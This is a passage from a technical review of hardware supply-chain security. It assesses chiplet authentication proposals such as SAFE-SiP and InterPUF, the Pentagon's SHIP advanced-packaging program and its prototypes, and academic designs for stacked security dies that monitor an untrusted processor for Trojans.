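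These measures would help against some kinds of cheating by a factory. Dielets on masks and wafers would make it harder to swap one mask or wafer for another between production steps. The self-test results could expose a chip whose circuits respond differently from the approved design. But a careful attacker would design a Trojan to stay inactive during known tests, so the chip would produce the expected results. The ledger would preserve those results, along with any false reading someone had entered. The claim is therefore plausible for substitution and crude alterations, but the slides describe no mechanism that would work against a well-hidden Trojan and report no experiment with one.

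SRI's own prototype also shows how much the program relied on commercial suppliers. Its dielet was made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for customers around the world. If TSMC counts as an untrusted factory, then the dielet meant to authenticate other chips came from one. Adding a second dielet to check the first would not solve this, because its manufacturer would have to be trusted too. The keys were stored on Amazon's cloud, so the system also relied on Amazon and on anyone at SRI with access to the account. The poster by Kane and colleagues also lists authors from Kyocera, Tozny, Tyfone and Incyte.

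Trusting these companies was reasonable given DARPA's stated goal, which was to make counterfeiting too complex and slow to be cost-effective. A counterfeiter who sells used chips for a few dollars each is unlikely to bribe a TSMC engineer or break into Amazon's key storage. For an attacker with a government's budget, however, one well-placed insider at one of these companies could be worth the expense.

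### SAFE-SiP: checking chiplets without sharing their signatures

More recent proposals try to spread authentication over several parties so that no one company holds all the secrets. In *SAFE-SiP*, Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2025) consider an integrator, a company that buys chiplets from several vendors and has an outside factory join them in one package. The integrator wants to know whether the chiplets are genuine, but the vendors don't want it to learn their chiplets' secret signatures, because it could use them to pass off unauthorized copies as genuine.

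SAFE-SiP uses multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. One such method is the garbled circuit, which replaces each bit with a random-looking label. Another party can calculate with the labels without learning which bits they represent. The scheme works as follows:

1. Each vendor builds a circuit into its chiplet that produces a signature. Further circuits garble the signature and calculate a hash, a short digest that changes completely if any part of the input changes. A 64-bit signature becomes 4,096 garbled bits at the highest security setting.
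2. The packaging factory assembles the chiplets and returns the package to the integrator.
3. When the package first starts up, a chiplet made by the integrator compares each vendor's garbled output with the value the vendor has led it to expect.
4. The package stores the verified hashes in memory that nobody can rewrite. It repeats the comparison at every start and disables any chiplet that fails.

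This scheme requires trust in the integrator's own chiplet, which makes the comparison, although Tashdid and colleagues call it zero-trust. In the paper's threat table, only the vendors are untrustworthy in one scenario, only the integrator in another, and only the packaging factory in the third. The table has no scenario in which the integrator and the vendors are both dishonest, which is closer to what two rival states would suspect of each other.

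Like SHIELD, SAFE-SiP checks only where a chiplet came from, even though its chiplets are wired together. The paper acknowledges that a factory could add a Trojan without disturbing the signature or the garbling, and that authentication alone would not detect it.

The team tested SAFE-SiP on five open processor and accelerator designs. They wrote its circuits in a hardware description language and used design software to translate them into standard 14-nanometer components. The added circuits increased component area by 1.15% to 7.92%. Power rose by 2% to 7% in four of the designs and by 30% to 34% in the smallest. An authentication took 96 to 192 clock cycles, or about one to two microseconds at the circuit's design speed of 100 megahertz. These overheads look acceptable for a large processor.

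The security results are less convincing. The paper estimates that a brute-force attack would take at least 2^192 steps, but this figure comes from multiplying the assumed strengths of the components, not from attacking the system. The design also has an unexplained conflict. The chiplets draw fresh random numbers to prevent an attacker from replaying old outputs, yet each later startup compares a new hash with a stored one. Fresh numbers should change the hash, but reusing the old ones would weaken the protection against replay. The designers would have to resolve this to build a working chip.

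### InterPUF: moving the check into the interposer

*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026), a later proposal from the same team, responds to SAFE-SiP's reliance on a central chiplet by putting the root of trust in the interposer that connects the chiplets. It assumes a reconfigurable interposer, whose wiring routes can change after manufacture. Such interposers are still mostly a research topic, and commercial packages generally use fixed wiring.

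The interposer sends signals along two routes of equal length and records which arrives first. Tiny manufacturing differences determine the result, so each pair of routes yields one bit of a physical unclonable function (PUF). For a grid of 16 by 16 routing points, the team expects 320 to 640 candidate bits, of which 60% to 80% would be stable enough to use. That gives 192 to 512 usable bits, so the low end would fall short of the 256 the scheme needs.

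The interposer hashes the stable bits into a digest R. At enrollment, each chiplet combines R with its own secret identity and signature to produce a commitment:

G = SHA-256(identity, signature, R, enrollment tag)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. To authenticate a chiplet, the chiplet and the interposer use a garbled circuit to recalculate G and compare it with the stored value, without revealing their secrets to each other. G addresses the binding problem by tying a chiplet's secret to one particular interposer, whereas SHIELD relied on a fragile die and a database entry to tie two pieces of silicon together. A genuine chiplet moved to another package should therefore fail the check. But G does not describe the chiplet's circuits, and the paper excludes chiplets whose designers have built in a Trojan.

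Enrollment again needs a trusted environment. The paper assumes one but places enrollment at an outside assembly and test company, with a signed test program and a security module to authenticate the equipment. It also assumes that the parties are at least "semi-honest", meaning they follow the protocol even if they try to learn more than they should. This assumption matters because the interposer prepares the garbled circuit, and in the basic form of the method a dishonest interposer could substitute a different circuit, such as one that reveals the chiplet's secret. Stronger versions can detect this with more overhead, but the paper does not test one.

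The interposer's maker also matters a great deal. The InterPUF abstract describes security without a centralized anchor, but the paper later calls authentication "a centralized task enforced at the interposer level". Leef warns that an active interposer with security functions is more exposed to attack than an ordinary chip because it has larger features and fewer layers. He would have it made in a trusted facility and keep its design files from outsiders. By his reasoning, InterPUF would remove the need for a trusted chiplet but require a trusted interposer factory.

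InterPUF's evidence comes from design software and simulation. The routing and PUF circuits added at most 0.23% to the area of the test designs, and each chiplet's encryption circuit added 0.48% to 2.02%. The PUF race takes about 2 nanoseconds, the hash takes less than 32 nanoseconds, and the garbled-circuit exchange takes an estimated 5 to 30 microseconds, so each would hardly delay a computer's start.

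The team tested the PUF on five simulated chips, and repeated readings of a bit agreed 98.2% of the time. They also trained a simple machine-learning model on 8,000 challenges and answers, and it predicted 3,000 new answers with 46.7% accuracy, no better than guessing. This is encouraging, but it covers only one simple attack on simulated chips. The model's accuracy may also be low partly because the interface hides the raw answers, so an attacker who could probe the interposer directly might do better.

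Reliability could be the harder test in silicon. A hash changes completely if one input bit is wrong, so all 256 bits have to be right at once. If each bit were independently correct 98.16% of the time, the unrounded figure, the chance of a correct digest would be

0.9816^256 ≈ 0.009,

or less than 1%. InterPUF therefore repeats its measurements, takes a majority vote and discards unstable bits. For the digest to be right 99% of the time, the error rate for each remaining bit would have to be about 4 in 100,000. The real chip would have to maintain that rate as its temperature and voltage changed and as it aged. Tashdid and colleagues have built neither a chip nor an FPGA prototype, though they plan both. The Defense Department PUF that failed in its first silicon is a reason to wait for those measurements, because uneven layout could bias InterPUF's races in the same direction on every copy.

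## Industrial demonstrations of mixed-source packages in SHIP

The State-of-the-Art Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging program (SHIP) produced working packages in which one company's dies pass data to another's. SHIELD's dielet had no wires to the chip beside it, and SAFE-SiP and InterPUF, whose chiplets do exchange signals, exist only as designs and simulations. SHIP's main purpose was to get modern packages into weapons systems, so its results are more relevant to manufacturing than to authentication.

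### Small orders and large factories

The Department of Defense describes its requirements as "low-volume, high-mix", meaning that it buys many kinds of chip and few of each. Advanced packaging lines are poorly suited to such orders because every new package needs a design, a test program and qualification tests, however few the customer wants. If this preparation cost $5 million, it would add $10 per package to an order of 500,000 but $10,000 per package to an order of 500. *Intel Agilex Direct Radio Frequency Multi Chip Package*, a paper by engineers at Intel and the Navy, says that before SHIP the department could get state-of-the-art chips only as off-the-shelf products.

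The Navy's Crane center in Indiana ran the program. It originally asked industry for a commercially owned facility that could handle designs classified up to secret, according to the trade site 3D InCites. The facility was also meant to serve universities and commercial companies, whose orders would keep it in business. Crane awarded the first contracts in less than 90 days (NSWC Crane, 2019). Intel and Qorvo won the second phase in October 2020, according to GovCon Wire's *BAE Receives Multichip Prototypes From Intel, Qorvo Under Pentagon's SHIP Program*.

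### Digital, radio and secure packaging

In *State of the Art (SOTA) Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging (SHIP) Program*, the program's manager, Crum (2022), described its three lines of work for a packaging conference.

SHIP Digital gives military customers access to Intel's existing commercial lines. It handles small orders mainly by reusing a catalog of chiplets, package types and finished designs that Intel builds up, from which a customer picks a standard combination or asks for a variation. An FPGA at the center of the package also helps, because customers can configure the same product for different weapons programs. Poonjolai and colleagues also sketch a version in which a custom chip replaces the FPGA to save power.

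Through SHIP RF, Qorvo offers design, packaging and assembly services for radio-frequency parts. Customers bring their own designs, and Qorvo supplies design kits (files containing the rules and models needed to make a design the production line can build). 3D InCites reported from the same conference that the packaging methods were already used in high volume overseas and that Qorvo was to set up a US factory for them. The first radio prototypes, which Crum calls "pipe cleaners", were partly a test of the production line.

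The third line, Secure Packaging, is for parts that are classified or fall under US arms-export rules. Its two tasks, according to Crum, are to develop a "portfolio of security solutions" and to demonstrate them in prototypes with side-by-side or stacked dies. His slides include year-by-year roadmaps for the digital and radio lines but none for this one.

The larger aim for all three was a business arrangement that would survive without government support, and Crum describes the prototypes as a way to test that arrangement. By this standard, a working package is only a partial success. Repeat orders at a price customers accept would be better evidence, but the program's public documents don't give prices or quantities.

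### Intel's bridge and the AIB interface

Two dies made by different companies need a physical path between them and an agreed way of sending signals along it. In SHIP Digital, Intel's Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) provides the path, and Intel's Advanced Interface Bus (AIB) sets the signaling rules.

An EMIB bridge is a sliver of silicon, less than 75 micrometers thick, that contains only wiring. Intel cuts a cavity into the package's organic base, glues the bridge inside and builds the last layers of the base over it. Two dies then sit on top, each overlapping one end of the bridge. In Poonjolai and colleagues' example, the wires are 2 micrometers wide with 2-micrometer gaps, so 250 of them fit along each millimeter of die edge. The dies' other connections go through the ordinary package base, which costs less than putting a silicon interposer under everything.

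The bridge is also easier to reason about than the interposer in InterPUF, because a bridge built as described has no transistors and therefore no circuit that could hide a Trojan. A dishonest maker could still supply a bridge that differs from the drawings.

Intel created AIB for its own products, and DARPA's CHIPS program (Common Heterogeneous Integration and IP Reuse Strategies) made it more widely known. The program is unrelated to the later CHIPS Act, which subsidizes chip factories. DARPA wanted designers to reuse circuit blocks as ready-made chiplets and to pay for the newest manufacturing process only where a circuit benefited from it. In July 2018 Intel offered AIB royalty-free to CHIPS participants and others (WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Opens AIB for DARPA's CHIPS Program as a Royalty-Free Interconnect Standard*, 2018). It later contributed the specification to the CHIPS Alliance, an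 industry consortium (AnandTech's *Intel Joins CHIPS Alliance, Contributes Advanced Interface Bus*).

An Intel poster for the program, DARPA's *Heterogeneous Integration Enables Next Generation Systems*, compares AIB with a typical high-speed serial link, the usual way to connect separate chips. AIB uses 1 picojoule per bit instead of 16 and carries 615 gigabits per second per millimeter of die edge instead of 96.

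The first SHIP package has four converters that digitize radio signals, each taking up to 64 billion samples per second. At 10 bits per sample, and with no processing to reduce the data first, they would send up to 2.56 trillion bits per second to the FPGA.

- Data rate: 4 × 64 billion × 10 = 2.56 trillion bits per second.
- With AIB: about 2.6 watts and 4.2 millimeters of die edge.
- With the serial link: about 41 watts and 27 millimeters of die edge.

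Based on the serial link's figures, the connection alone could use more power than a small drone can spare and more die edge than a small chiplet has.

A security die that only answered challenges would send far less data and could use a slow link. One that monitored a processor's memory traffic would need something like AIB. However, AIB covers only the physical layer, which concerns how bits travel. It does not establish which die is sending them or whether that die is genuine. Engineers would have to add an authentication scheme that both companies agreed on.

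### The first prototypes

Intel and Qorvo handed over their first devices on April 6, 2023, at the Virginia offices of BAE Systems, Inc., a large defense contractor. Intel's device was MCP-1, a multi-chip package, and Qorvo's was MCM-1, a multi-chip module. NSTXL (2023), which manages the contracts, called the event a ceremonial handoff.

MCP-1 has three kinds of die. The FPGA, made on Intel's 10-nanometer process, has 1.4 million logic elements and a four-core processor. A transceiver chiplet handles fast external digital links. A converter chiplet has four converters for incoming radio signals and four for outgoing ones. Outside companies developed the converter chiplets with Intel to fit EMIB and AIB. MCP-1 is therefore an example of one company's die working beside another's, although the two sides designed the connection together.

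| Device | Supplier | Contents | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-1 | Intel | FPGA, one converter chiplet, one transceiver chiplet | Handed to BAE Systems in April 2023 |
| MCM-1 | Qorvo | Radio-frequency module, dies not listed in the announcement | Handed to BAE Systems in April 2023 |
| MCP-2 | Intel, later its subsidiary Altera | FPGA, two converter chiplets, two transceiver chiplets | Flown on a drone, announced September 2024 |
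| MCP-3 and MCP-4 | Intel | Not specified | Planned on the 2022 roadmap |

Intel advertised up to 10 times the advantage in size, weight and power over any other product on the market. Poonjolai and colleagues compare the package with a circuit built from separate components, and give the advantage as 8 to 10 times in one passage and "up to 8x" in their conclusion. None of these figures is broken down into separate savings for size, weight and power. Shenoy and colleagues wrote that studies to quantify the benefits were still under way after the first prototypes had been delivered. A large saving is plausible, since one package replaces several on a circuit board, but the exact multiple is a supplier's estimate.

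Intel also said it had delivered MCP-1 six quarters ahead of schedule, which would put the deadline around October 2024. But Crum's March 2022 slides showed planned deliveries starting in fiscal year 2022, which ended that September. By that plan, the April 2023 handoff was at least six months late. Both dates could be right if the contract allowed much more time than the program's working plan, or if Intel had shipped some units before the ceremony. Without the contract schedule, Intel's claim is weak evidence of how fast such a package can go from order to delivery.

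The reliability results are more informative. Poonjolai and colleagues put at least 135 randomly chosen MCP-1 packages from three production lots through stress tests, including 1,000 cycles between −55 °C and 125 °C, 1,000 hours at 150 °C, and 1,000 hours of heat and humidity with the power on. None failed. Intel also ran longer tests on samples of 240 of a larger package with eight bridges, built for the purpose, also without failures.

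Zero failures in a sample does not mean a failure rate of zero. With 135 units, the highest rate p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^135 = 0.05, so p ≈ 2.2%.

The test therefore can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 2 in 100 packages under the same stress. But the conditions are much harsher than normal use, so the result is still good evidence that dies from different designers can stay connected through years of service. None of the tests examined whether a die could resist deliberate removal or replacement.

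### From delivery to military use

Many working defense prototypes are never used because no weapons program has the budget or time to adopt them. The Pentagon set up a pilot called STAMP (Stimulating Transition for Advanced Microelectronics Packaging) to place SHIP's four planned digital packages in existing programs. According to Janes (2023), the pilot was to match each prototype with a program office that could use it.

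The most substantial result came from Lockheed Martin (2024), which put MCP-2 in an electronic-warfare receiver and flew it on a small drone at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground. The Pentagon had given the company less than 12 months to reach a flight demonstration. The receiver detected, identified and located radio emitters, so the package worked in flight. Lockheed also designed the equipment for electronic attack, but its announcement reports success only in receiving signals.

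This was a demonstration, and Lockheed Martin described moving the technology into regular military programs as future work. Altera, which makes MCP-2, calls it production quality in *Redefining Defense Technology*. BAE Systems also planned to put the first prototypes into a regular program, but none of the public accounts confirms that a SHIP package has entered service. Secrecy could explain the lack of confirmation, as it could with SHIELD, because electronic-warfare equipment is a sensitive subject.

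Lockheed Martin also describes MCP-2 as a commercial chip that it adapted for electronic warfare. This is encouraging for SHIP's business arrangement, because the military does not have to pay all the preparation costs if Altera can sell the same package to civilian customers.

A follow-on project, STEAM PIPE, pays for more packages, intended first for particular military systems and then for wider use. Seven recipients, including Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Marvell's government arm and the FPGA maker Xilinx, received the first awards in March 2024 (NSTXL's *Strategic Transition of Microelectronics to Accelerate Modernization*). Intel, Raytheon and Jariet Technologies received a second round in January 2025, according to NSTXL's *S2MARTS Project Overviews*. The awards suggest that the Pentagon thought the approach worth extending, but they are not yet evidence that the packages perform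 well.

### What the assembler must receive

When Shenoy and colleagues say that dies can come from any foundry, they are describing what this kind of packaging makes possible. Poonjolai and colleagues list almost the same benefits but say, more cautiously, that the dies come from "multiple foundries". They name Intel's own process for the FPGA and do not say who manufactured the converter chiplet. MCP-1 is therefore confirmed to contain dies from more than one designer, but it is unclear how many foundries made them.

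An assembler cannot simply mount a bare die from an unknown factory. The Navy's original request required dies from different foundries and design teams to meet the CHIPS program's interface standards, and an outside supplier has to provide much more than compliance with those standards.

The dies have to be tested before they reach the assembler, because replacing a bad one after several have been joined is often impossible. *Architecting Chiplets for Product Manufacturing Test Resiliency* warns that one defective die will often mean scrapping the whole package. According to Tadayon, an Intel engineer, the yield of a stack (the share that works) is the product of the yields of its parts. With five dies, about 95% of packages work if each die has a 99% yield, but only 77% work if each has a 95% yield.

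A faulty security die in an expensive package can waste far more than its own price, because the other parts are scrapped with it. If those parts are worth $5,000 and 1% of security dies prove faulty, the scrapped parts cost an average of $50 per package, even if each die costs only a few cents. The host's manufacturer would want strong proof of the die's quality before accepting it.

Such proof is hard to get when only a few parts are made. A presentation from MEPTEC, a packaging industry group, argues that a "known good" die is really "Known Not Bad", since tests can rule out only the faults they are designed to detect. The presenter also complains of building too few modules of any one type to collect reliability statistics. Custom security dies made for a few thousand packages could have the same problem.

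The assembler also needs interface data, meaning the location of each connection point, its required voltage and timing, and the signals the die needs to start. On the EMIB bridge that Poonjolai and colleagues describe, the connection points are 55 micrometers apart, so a die with a different spacing would need a different bridge or a redesign. AIB specifies much of this for dies that use it. An older die without AIB would need a new version or an adapter chiplet.

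The assembler also needs mechanical models of the dies. Silicon and the package base expand by different amounts when heated, which can crack a connection or bend the package. To predict this, the assembler needs each die's dimensions, thickness, materials and heat output. 3D InCites' *Five Workflows for Tackling Heterogeneous Integration of Chiplets for 2.5D/3D* recommends that suppliers include these models in each chiplet's design kit.

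DARPA (2025) describes a comparable exchange at a packaging foundry it funds, where outside designers provide data on their chiplets and receive an assembly design kit. The foundry released the first version of its kit in June 2025 and planned to add automatic checks of three-dimensional layouts in March 2026. Even a foundry built for outside customers was still developing the kit that designers need to make their dies fit together.

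Finally, the assembler needs a way to test each die inside the package, where probes can no longer reach most of its connections. Industry standards define test ports for this purpose. Chip Scale Review (2023) explains that an outside chiplet should arrive already tested, needs its own production test program, and must be tested again after assembly. Intel had to develop a partly custom tester for the radio converters in SHIP Digital, with 16 radio ports and coverage of frequencies up to 40 gigahertz.

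Test access is awkward for a security die because a test port lets engineers set the die's internal state and read it back, which is what someone trying to steal a key would want to do. The designer could disable the port permanently before loading the key, but then nobody could use it to investigate a later fault. Alternatively, the die could test itself and report only a pass or a failure, but the assembler would then have to trust that result.

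The supplier can meet all of these requirements without revealing the die's full circuit design, because an assembler can mount and test a chiplet knowing only its external behavior. This protects the supplier's intellectual property, one of the benefits the Pentagon wanted, but it also means assembly gives little protection against a Trojan in the die. "Any foundry" is therefore accurate for a supplier willing to meet the assembler's standards and share the necessary data, but misleading if readers take it to mean that the foundry's honesty no longer matters.

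### Assemblers other than Intel

In MCP-1, Intel designed and manufactured the FPGA, created the bridge and the interface, and assembled and tested the package. Although the parts came from different companies, trusting the package still mostly meant trusting Intel. A security die meant to check its host gains less from being made by another company if the host's maker installs it.

It is also technically possible for a defense contractor, instead of the processor's manufacturer, to assemble the package. In ASDNews' *RTX Works With AMD to Develop Next-gen Multi-Chip Package* (2024), Raytheon announced that it would mount commercial chiplets from AMD and other partners on an interposer that Raytheon designs and makes in Lompoc, California. The announcement marks the start of the contract and includes no test results.

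The Pentagon is also paying for independent packaging capacity through RESHAPE, a program to bring packaging steps back to the United States. One award went to Micross, which packages other firms' dies and has a site in North Carolina. It is worth up to $134.3 million, with $45.6 million committed at the start (I-Connect007's *$134.3M DoD Contract Expands Micross Advanced Interconnect OSAT Capabilities in the US* (2023)). Much of the work is on bumping, which adds tiny metal contacts to a finished wafer so that its dies can connect to a package. Micross is equipping its line for 300-millimeter wafers, the size that advanced factories use; earlier production at the site used 200-millimeter wafers. In November 2025, 3D InCites' *IFTLE 647 Micross AIT on Track to Deliver 300mm Bumping Onshore* (2025) reported that the work was on schedule.

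In promotional text on the trade site Military Embedded Systems, Micross offers this service for advanced wafers from any foundry in the world. The investment shows that accepting wafers from any foundry depends on having ordinary machinery. Until an independent US assembler can handle 300-millimeter wafers, a customer may have to go to the chipmaker or to Asia.

RESHAPE and a related fund also pay for interposers and for substrates, the wired bases that the dies sit on. A workshop program, GOMACTech's *On-shore Advanced Packaging Capabilities* (2024), lists a different company for almost every step. Splitting the work this way reduces dependence on a single firm, but each partly finished package then passes from company to company, and a buyer who wanted to guard against substitution would have to track it at every transfer.

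### No publicly named security die

SHIP's public documents do not identify a security die from a separate source. Crum refers to a "portfolio of security solutions" but does not list its contents. Shenoy and colleagues describe a plan to add security features, optical links and stacked dies once they were ready for production. Intel said in 2020 that the second phase would advance security protocols for mixed packages and combine special-purpose government chips with Intel's own products, but did not say what the government chips would do. Poonjolai and colleagues report only that an analysis of supply-chain threats had begun under the Pentagon's quantifiable-assurance approach.

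A security die may still exist. The Secure Packaging line was for classified and export-controlled parts, and its designers would have had good reason to keep the details private. An FPGA can also contain its own security circuits, but these are part of the host die and come from the same manufacturer. Outsiders therefore can't count SHIP as a tested example of one die protecting another.

The public documents also report no trial in which someone swapped a chiplet for a counterfeit, added a Trojan or tampered with a finished package to see whether the process would catch it. They don't describe MCP-1 checking its converter chiplet's identity at startup, either.

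That converter, an outside company's die wired to a powerful host, is still the closest public parallel. It helps in judging whether a manufacturer could install a security die, but less in judging whether the die would work as intended. Users would notice a faulty converter because the radio would stop working properly, whereas a security die altered to overlook violations could pass every production test and run for years without anyone noticing the alteration.

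## Design studies of a trusted die that watches an untrusted one

The closest technical precedents for a die that monitors its host are academic designs. Researchers tested them in simulation, on FPGAs or as computer-generated layouts. None of the studies describes a finished chip, and none of the designs is known to have entered service.

The most developed line of work came from the Naval Postgraduate School and the University of California between 2010 and 2013. Like SHIP, it started from the high cost of making advanced chips in small numbers. Huffmire and colleagues wrote that this cost left critical systems such as the Space Shuttle with slower components than a game console.

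In their stacked design, the host die, or "computation plane", is an ordinary commercial processor, and the security die is the "control plane". An ordinary factory would make the host, and a trusted factory would make the security die, possibly in a much older and cheaper process. The processor's manufacturer could sell the same host to everyone, and only customers who wanted the security die would pay for it.

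### Three uses of the stacked die

Huffmire and colleagues illustrate the possible uses with two processor cores that exchange data over a bus, a shared set of wires.

- **Alternate service.** The bus is on the security die, and the cores reach it through vertical wires called posts. The security die can then allow traffic only at certain times or in one direction. It could also store keys or encrypt data for the host.
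- **Isolation.** The host has its own bus, but the security die can switch it off or divert its traffic. In the same way, it could keep two programs from sharing a region of memory.
- **Passive monitoring.** The security die only copies the traffic on the host's bus. Besides logging memory accesses, it could follow sensitive data through the processor or look for errors in the host's arithmetic.

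A separate security chip on the same circuit board could provide an alternate service such as encryption, but it could not monitor or override signals inside the host because it can reach only the host's external pins. Its connection would also be much slower than a stacked die's. Drawing on published figures, Valamehr and colleagues give an off-chip bus a width of up to 8 bytes and a speed of about 400 megahertz, and a stacked connection a width of up to 128 bytes and a speed of more than 2 gigahertz. That works out to 3.2 and 256 gigabytes per second, an 80-fold difference.

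### Changes to the host die

Reading a signal is fairly simple, since a post can carry a copy of it to the die above. Blocking a signal is harder because the upper die cannot cut a wire in the die below, so the host's designer has to build a switch into the wire beforehand.

The switch is a transistor that the security die controls through a post. A resistor keeps it closed when no security die is present, so the processor works normally for customers who don't buy one. Many chips already contain similar switches that save power by turning off idle sections. With a few such parts, the security die can do five things to a signal:

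| Operation | Effect | Posts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping | Copies the signal to the security die | 2 |
| Disabling | Stops the signal | 1 |
| Rerouting | Sends the signal only to the security die | 3 |
| Inserting | Adds a signal from the security die | 2 |
| Overriding | Replaces the host's signal with one from the security die | 3 |

The host's designer may not know which of these a future customer will want. Valamehr, Sherwood and colleagues therefore designed a general-purpose socket that can perform any of the basic operations (*A 3-D Split Manufacturing Approach to Trustworthy System Development*, 2013). Design software estimated its area at 84.1 units, compared with 240,000 for a simple processor.

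128 × 84.1 ≈ 10,765 units, or about 4.5% of the processor's area.

The percentage would be smaller for a large modern processor if the number of sockets stayed the same. But 128 sockets cover only a tiny fraction of a processor's signals, and the article calls it infeasible to provide one for every signal, so the designer has to choose the important ones before manufacture. A customer who later wants to monitor a signal that has no socket needs a new version of the host.

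The socket also has to be safe for the host. *A 3D Split Manufacturing Approach to Trustworthy System Development* (Valamehr, Sherwood and colleagues, 2012), a longer account of the work, describes a flaw in a first version of the socket. Anyone who could drive two of its posts at once could push a signal backward through the part meant only for reading, which would cause a short circuit and unpredictable behavior in the host. A different type of buffer fixed the problem. The host's owner would therefore want proof that a "read-only" connection used for passive monitoring cannot write.

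### Costs of a cache monitor

The most detailed overhead figures are for a security die that protects a cache, the small, fast memory inside a processor. A program can spy on another that shares its cache by filling part of the cache with its own data and waiting while the other program encrypts something. The other program's data displaces some of the spy's. When the spy next reads its own data, it can tell from the slow reads which parts of the cache the other program used, and it can gradually work out the encryption key.

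In the 2010 design by Valamehr and colleagues, the security die records which program, if any, has locked each line of the cache. If another program is about to displace a locked line, the security die overrides the cache's write signal, so the line stays in the cache.

On an FPGA, the cache ran at about 151 megahertz with or without the monitor. The monitor alone could run at 217 megahertz, so a check takes about 4.6 nanoseconds, compared with 6.6 nanoseconds for a cache cycle. The FPGA test did not include the vertical connections between the dies, but the longest published delay for those was 0.29 nanoseconds, which would still leave the check well within the cycle.

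The monitor used 291 of the FPGA's small logic blocks, compared with 468 for the cache and its controller. That is large relative to this simple cache, but most of the monitor's circuitry would go on the security die. A small ARM processor used as the host would need fewer than 100 posts. Valamehr and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that passive monitoring alone would add less than 2% to the host's area.

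Locking part of a cache reduces performance because it leaves less space for everything else. The team simulated standard benchmark programs with a quarter of a 32-kilobyte cache locked, and the number of instructions completed per clock cycle fell by an average of 0.2%. The results omit seven of the suite's 26 programs because of technical problems.

Neither paper measures power use. The 2010 paper predicts a slight increase, and the 2013 article infers from other research that a stacked security die would generally use less power than a separate security chip. That saving is plausible because short wires take less energy to drive than long ones. But stacked dies are harder to cool, and neither paper measures how much hotter the pair would run.

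The team tried two other security functions on FPGAs. One encrypted data on its way to memory. The other, called a regulator, gave every memory address one of four classification levels and made the processor skip instructions above the running program's level. The test program had about ten instructions. The regulator contained the same control circuitry as the processor it supervised, according to the 2012 report by Valamehr and colleagues. If other monitors also need a copy of this circuitry, they will have to be larger for more complex processors.

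These results suggest that a security die need not slow a simple processor much. They do not show how much it would slow a large one, and the prototype stacked chip was still only planned in 2013.

### When the host need not be trusted

If the whole system were only as trustworthy as the host, there would be little reason to add a security die. Huffmire and colleagues argue that the host "need not be independently trustworthy" for the joined dies to provide certain trustworthy functions. Their argument rests on five premises, the last of which they treat as a limit on the threats they consider:

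1. A function is trustworthy if no less trustworthy component can attack it and it does not depend on any such component.
2. The security die is trustworthy, because a trusted factory made it and experts evaluated it separately from the host.
3. No post allows the host to alter the security die, flood it with requests or send it a damaging voltage.
4. The function does not need the host for power, communication, timing, memory or calculations.
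5. The host contains no hardware Trojan, so each post connects to the signal that its designers intended.

The first premise is standard in computer security. An operating system's security core, for example, should never rely on the applications it controls. The second is reasonable for a buyer with access to a trusted factory, and a small, single-purpose die is easier to evaluate than a full processor.

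Meeting the third premise mostly takes careful design. The fourth is harder to meet because two joined dies share power and communications, and may also share a cooling system. If they do, malicious software could run the host hot enough to make the chip fail or trigger an automatic shutdown. SHIELD's dielet avoided most such problems by having no wired connection to its host, but a monitor needs one.

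Huffmire and colleagues suggest giving the security die its own connection to the outside through dedicated pins, a test port, a short-range radio or an optical link. The two dies could also share pins, with the security die scheduling their turns. Separate connections would be best for security but may be costly, and most of the alternatives require changes to the package or circuit board. They mention wireless transmission and future packaging methods as ways to supply power. The team had not tested these preliminary ideas.

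The cache monitor depends on the host for two pieces of information. A register on the host identifies the program making each memory request, and the host's instructions or operating system specify which requests should lock a cache line. If malicious software could change either one, the security die would enforce the wrong rule even if it worked as designed.

The fifth premise limits the claim the most. An "untrustworthy" host here means one with malicious software or accidental design flaws. With a Trojan in the host, a post might carry false data, or a blocked signal might have a second path. A Trojan could also defeat the security die's own protections. The consequences differ by function:

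| Function of the security die | Host with malicious software or accidental flaws | Host with a Trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Storing keys and encrypting data | Can work if the die has its own power and communications | The Trojan might attack the die through the posts |
| Blocking or diverting a signal | Can work where the host has a suitable socket | The signal might have another path |
| Recording the host's activity | Can work for signals with sockets | The recorded signals might be false |
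| Remaining in operation | Needs independent power and sufficient cooling | Needs the same, plus protection from electrical attack |

Whatever the state of the host, the claim does not cover protection against physical probing or against someone who infers the security die's secrets from its power use or radio emissions. The 2013 article by Valamehr and colleagues argues that stacked dies are harder to probe than two chips on a board because the connections are sealed between the dies. It acknowledges that a professional attacker could grind one die away.

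Huffmire and colleagues did not believe it was yet possible to make a highly trustworthy system by adding a layer to a host riddled with Trojans. Their claim for the added layer is convincing for a host with a sound design but unsound software. It is much less reassuring to a buyer who suspects the host's factory.

### An execution monitor for Trojans

Michael Bilzor, one of Huffmire's coauthors, examined the threat that the earlier work had excluded. His Naval Postgraduate School conference paper, *3D Execution Monitor (3D-EM)* (Bilzor, 2011), proposed using the security die to detect Trojans while the host runs. Because such a monitor keeps checking in the field, it might catch a Trojan that had stayed inactive during factory tests.

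Bilzor used the ZPU, a small open-source 32-bit processor. It handles one instruction at a time and has none of the features that let modern processors work on several at once. He built the monitor in four steps:

1. He went through the design by hand and identified the signals that control how the processor carries out instructions. Monitoring them would take about 50 posts.
2. He listed the processor's internal states. There were 23, and the ZPU's source code already gave them names.
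3. He worked out which moves from one state to another the design allows, and put all 112 in a table.
4. He designed a circuit that compares the processor's behavior with the table. It checks whether each move is on the list and whether the control signals changed as they should.

In the first simulation, the unmodified ZPU ran a program with a broad mix of its instructions, and the monitor raised no false alarm. Bilzor then altered the processor. One version counted several visits to its idle state, then wrongly turned on the signal for handling an interrupt. Another jumped from the idle state to a state the design does not allow it to enter from there. The monitor detected both changes.

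The paper reports no misses, but the test was easy. Bilzor designed both the monitor and the alterations, and each alteration broke a rule that was already in the table. He describes the alterations as basic anomalies that did nothing malicious. He planned a harder test using Trojans designed by people who did not know how the monitor worked, which would have given a much better idea of the monitor's detection rate.

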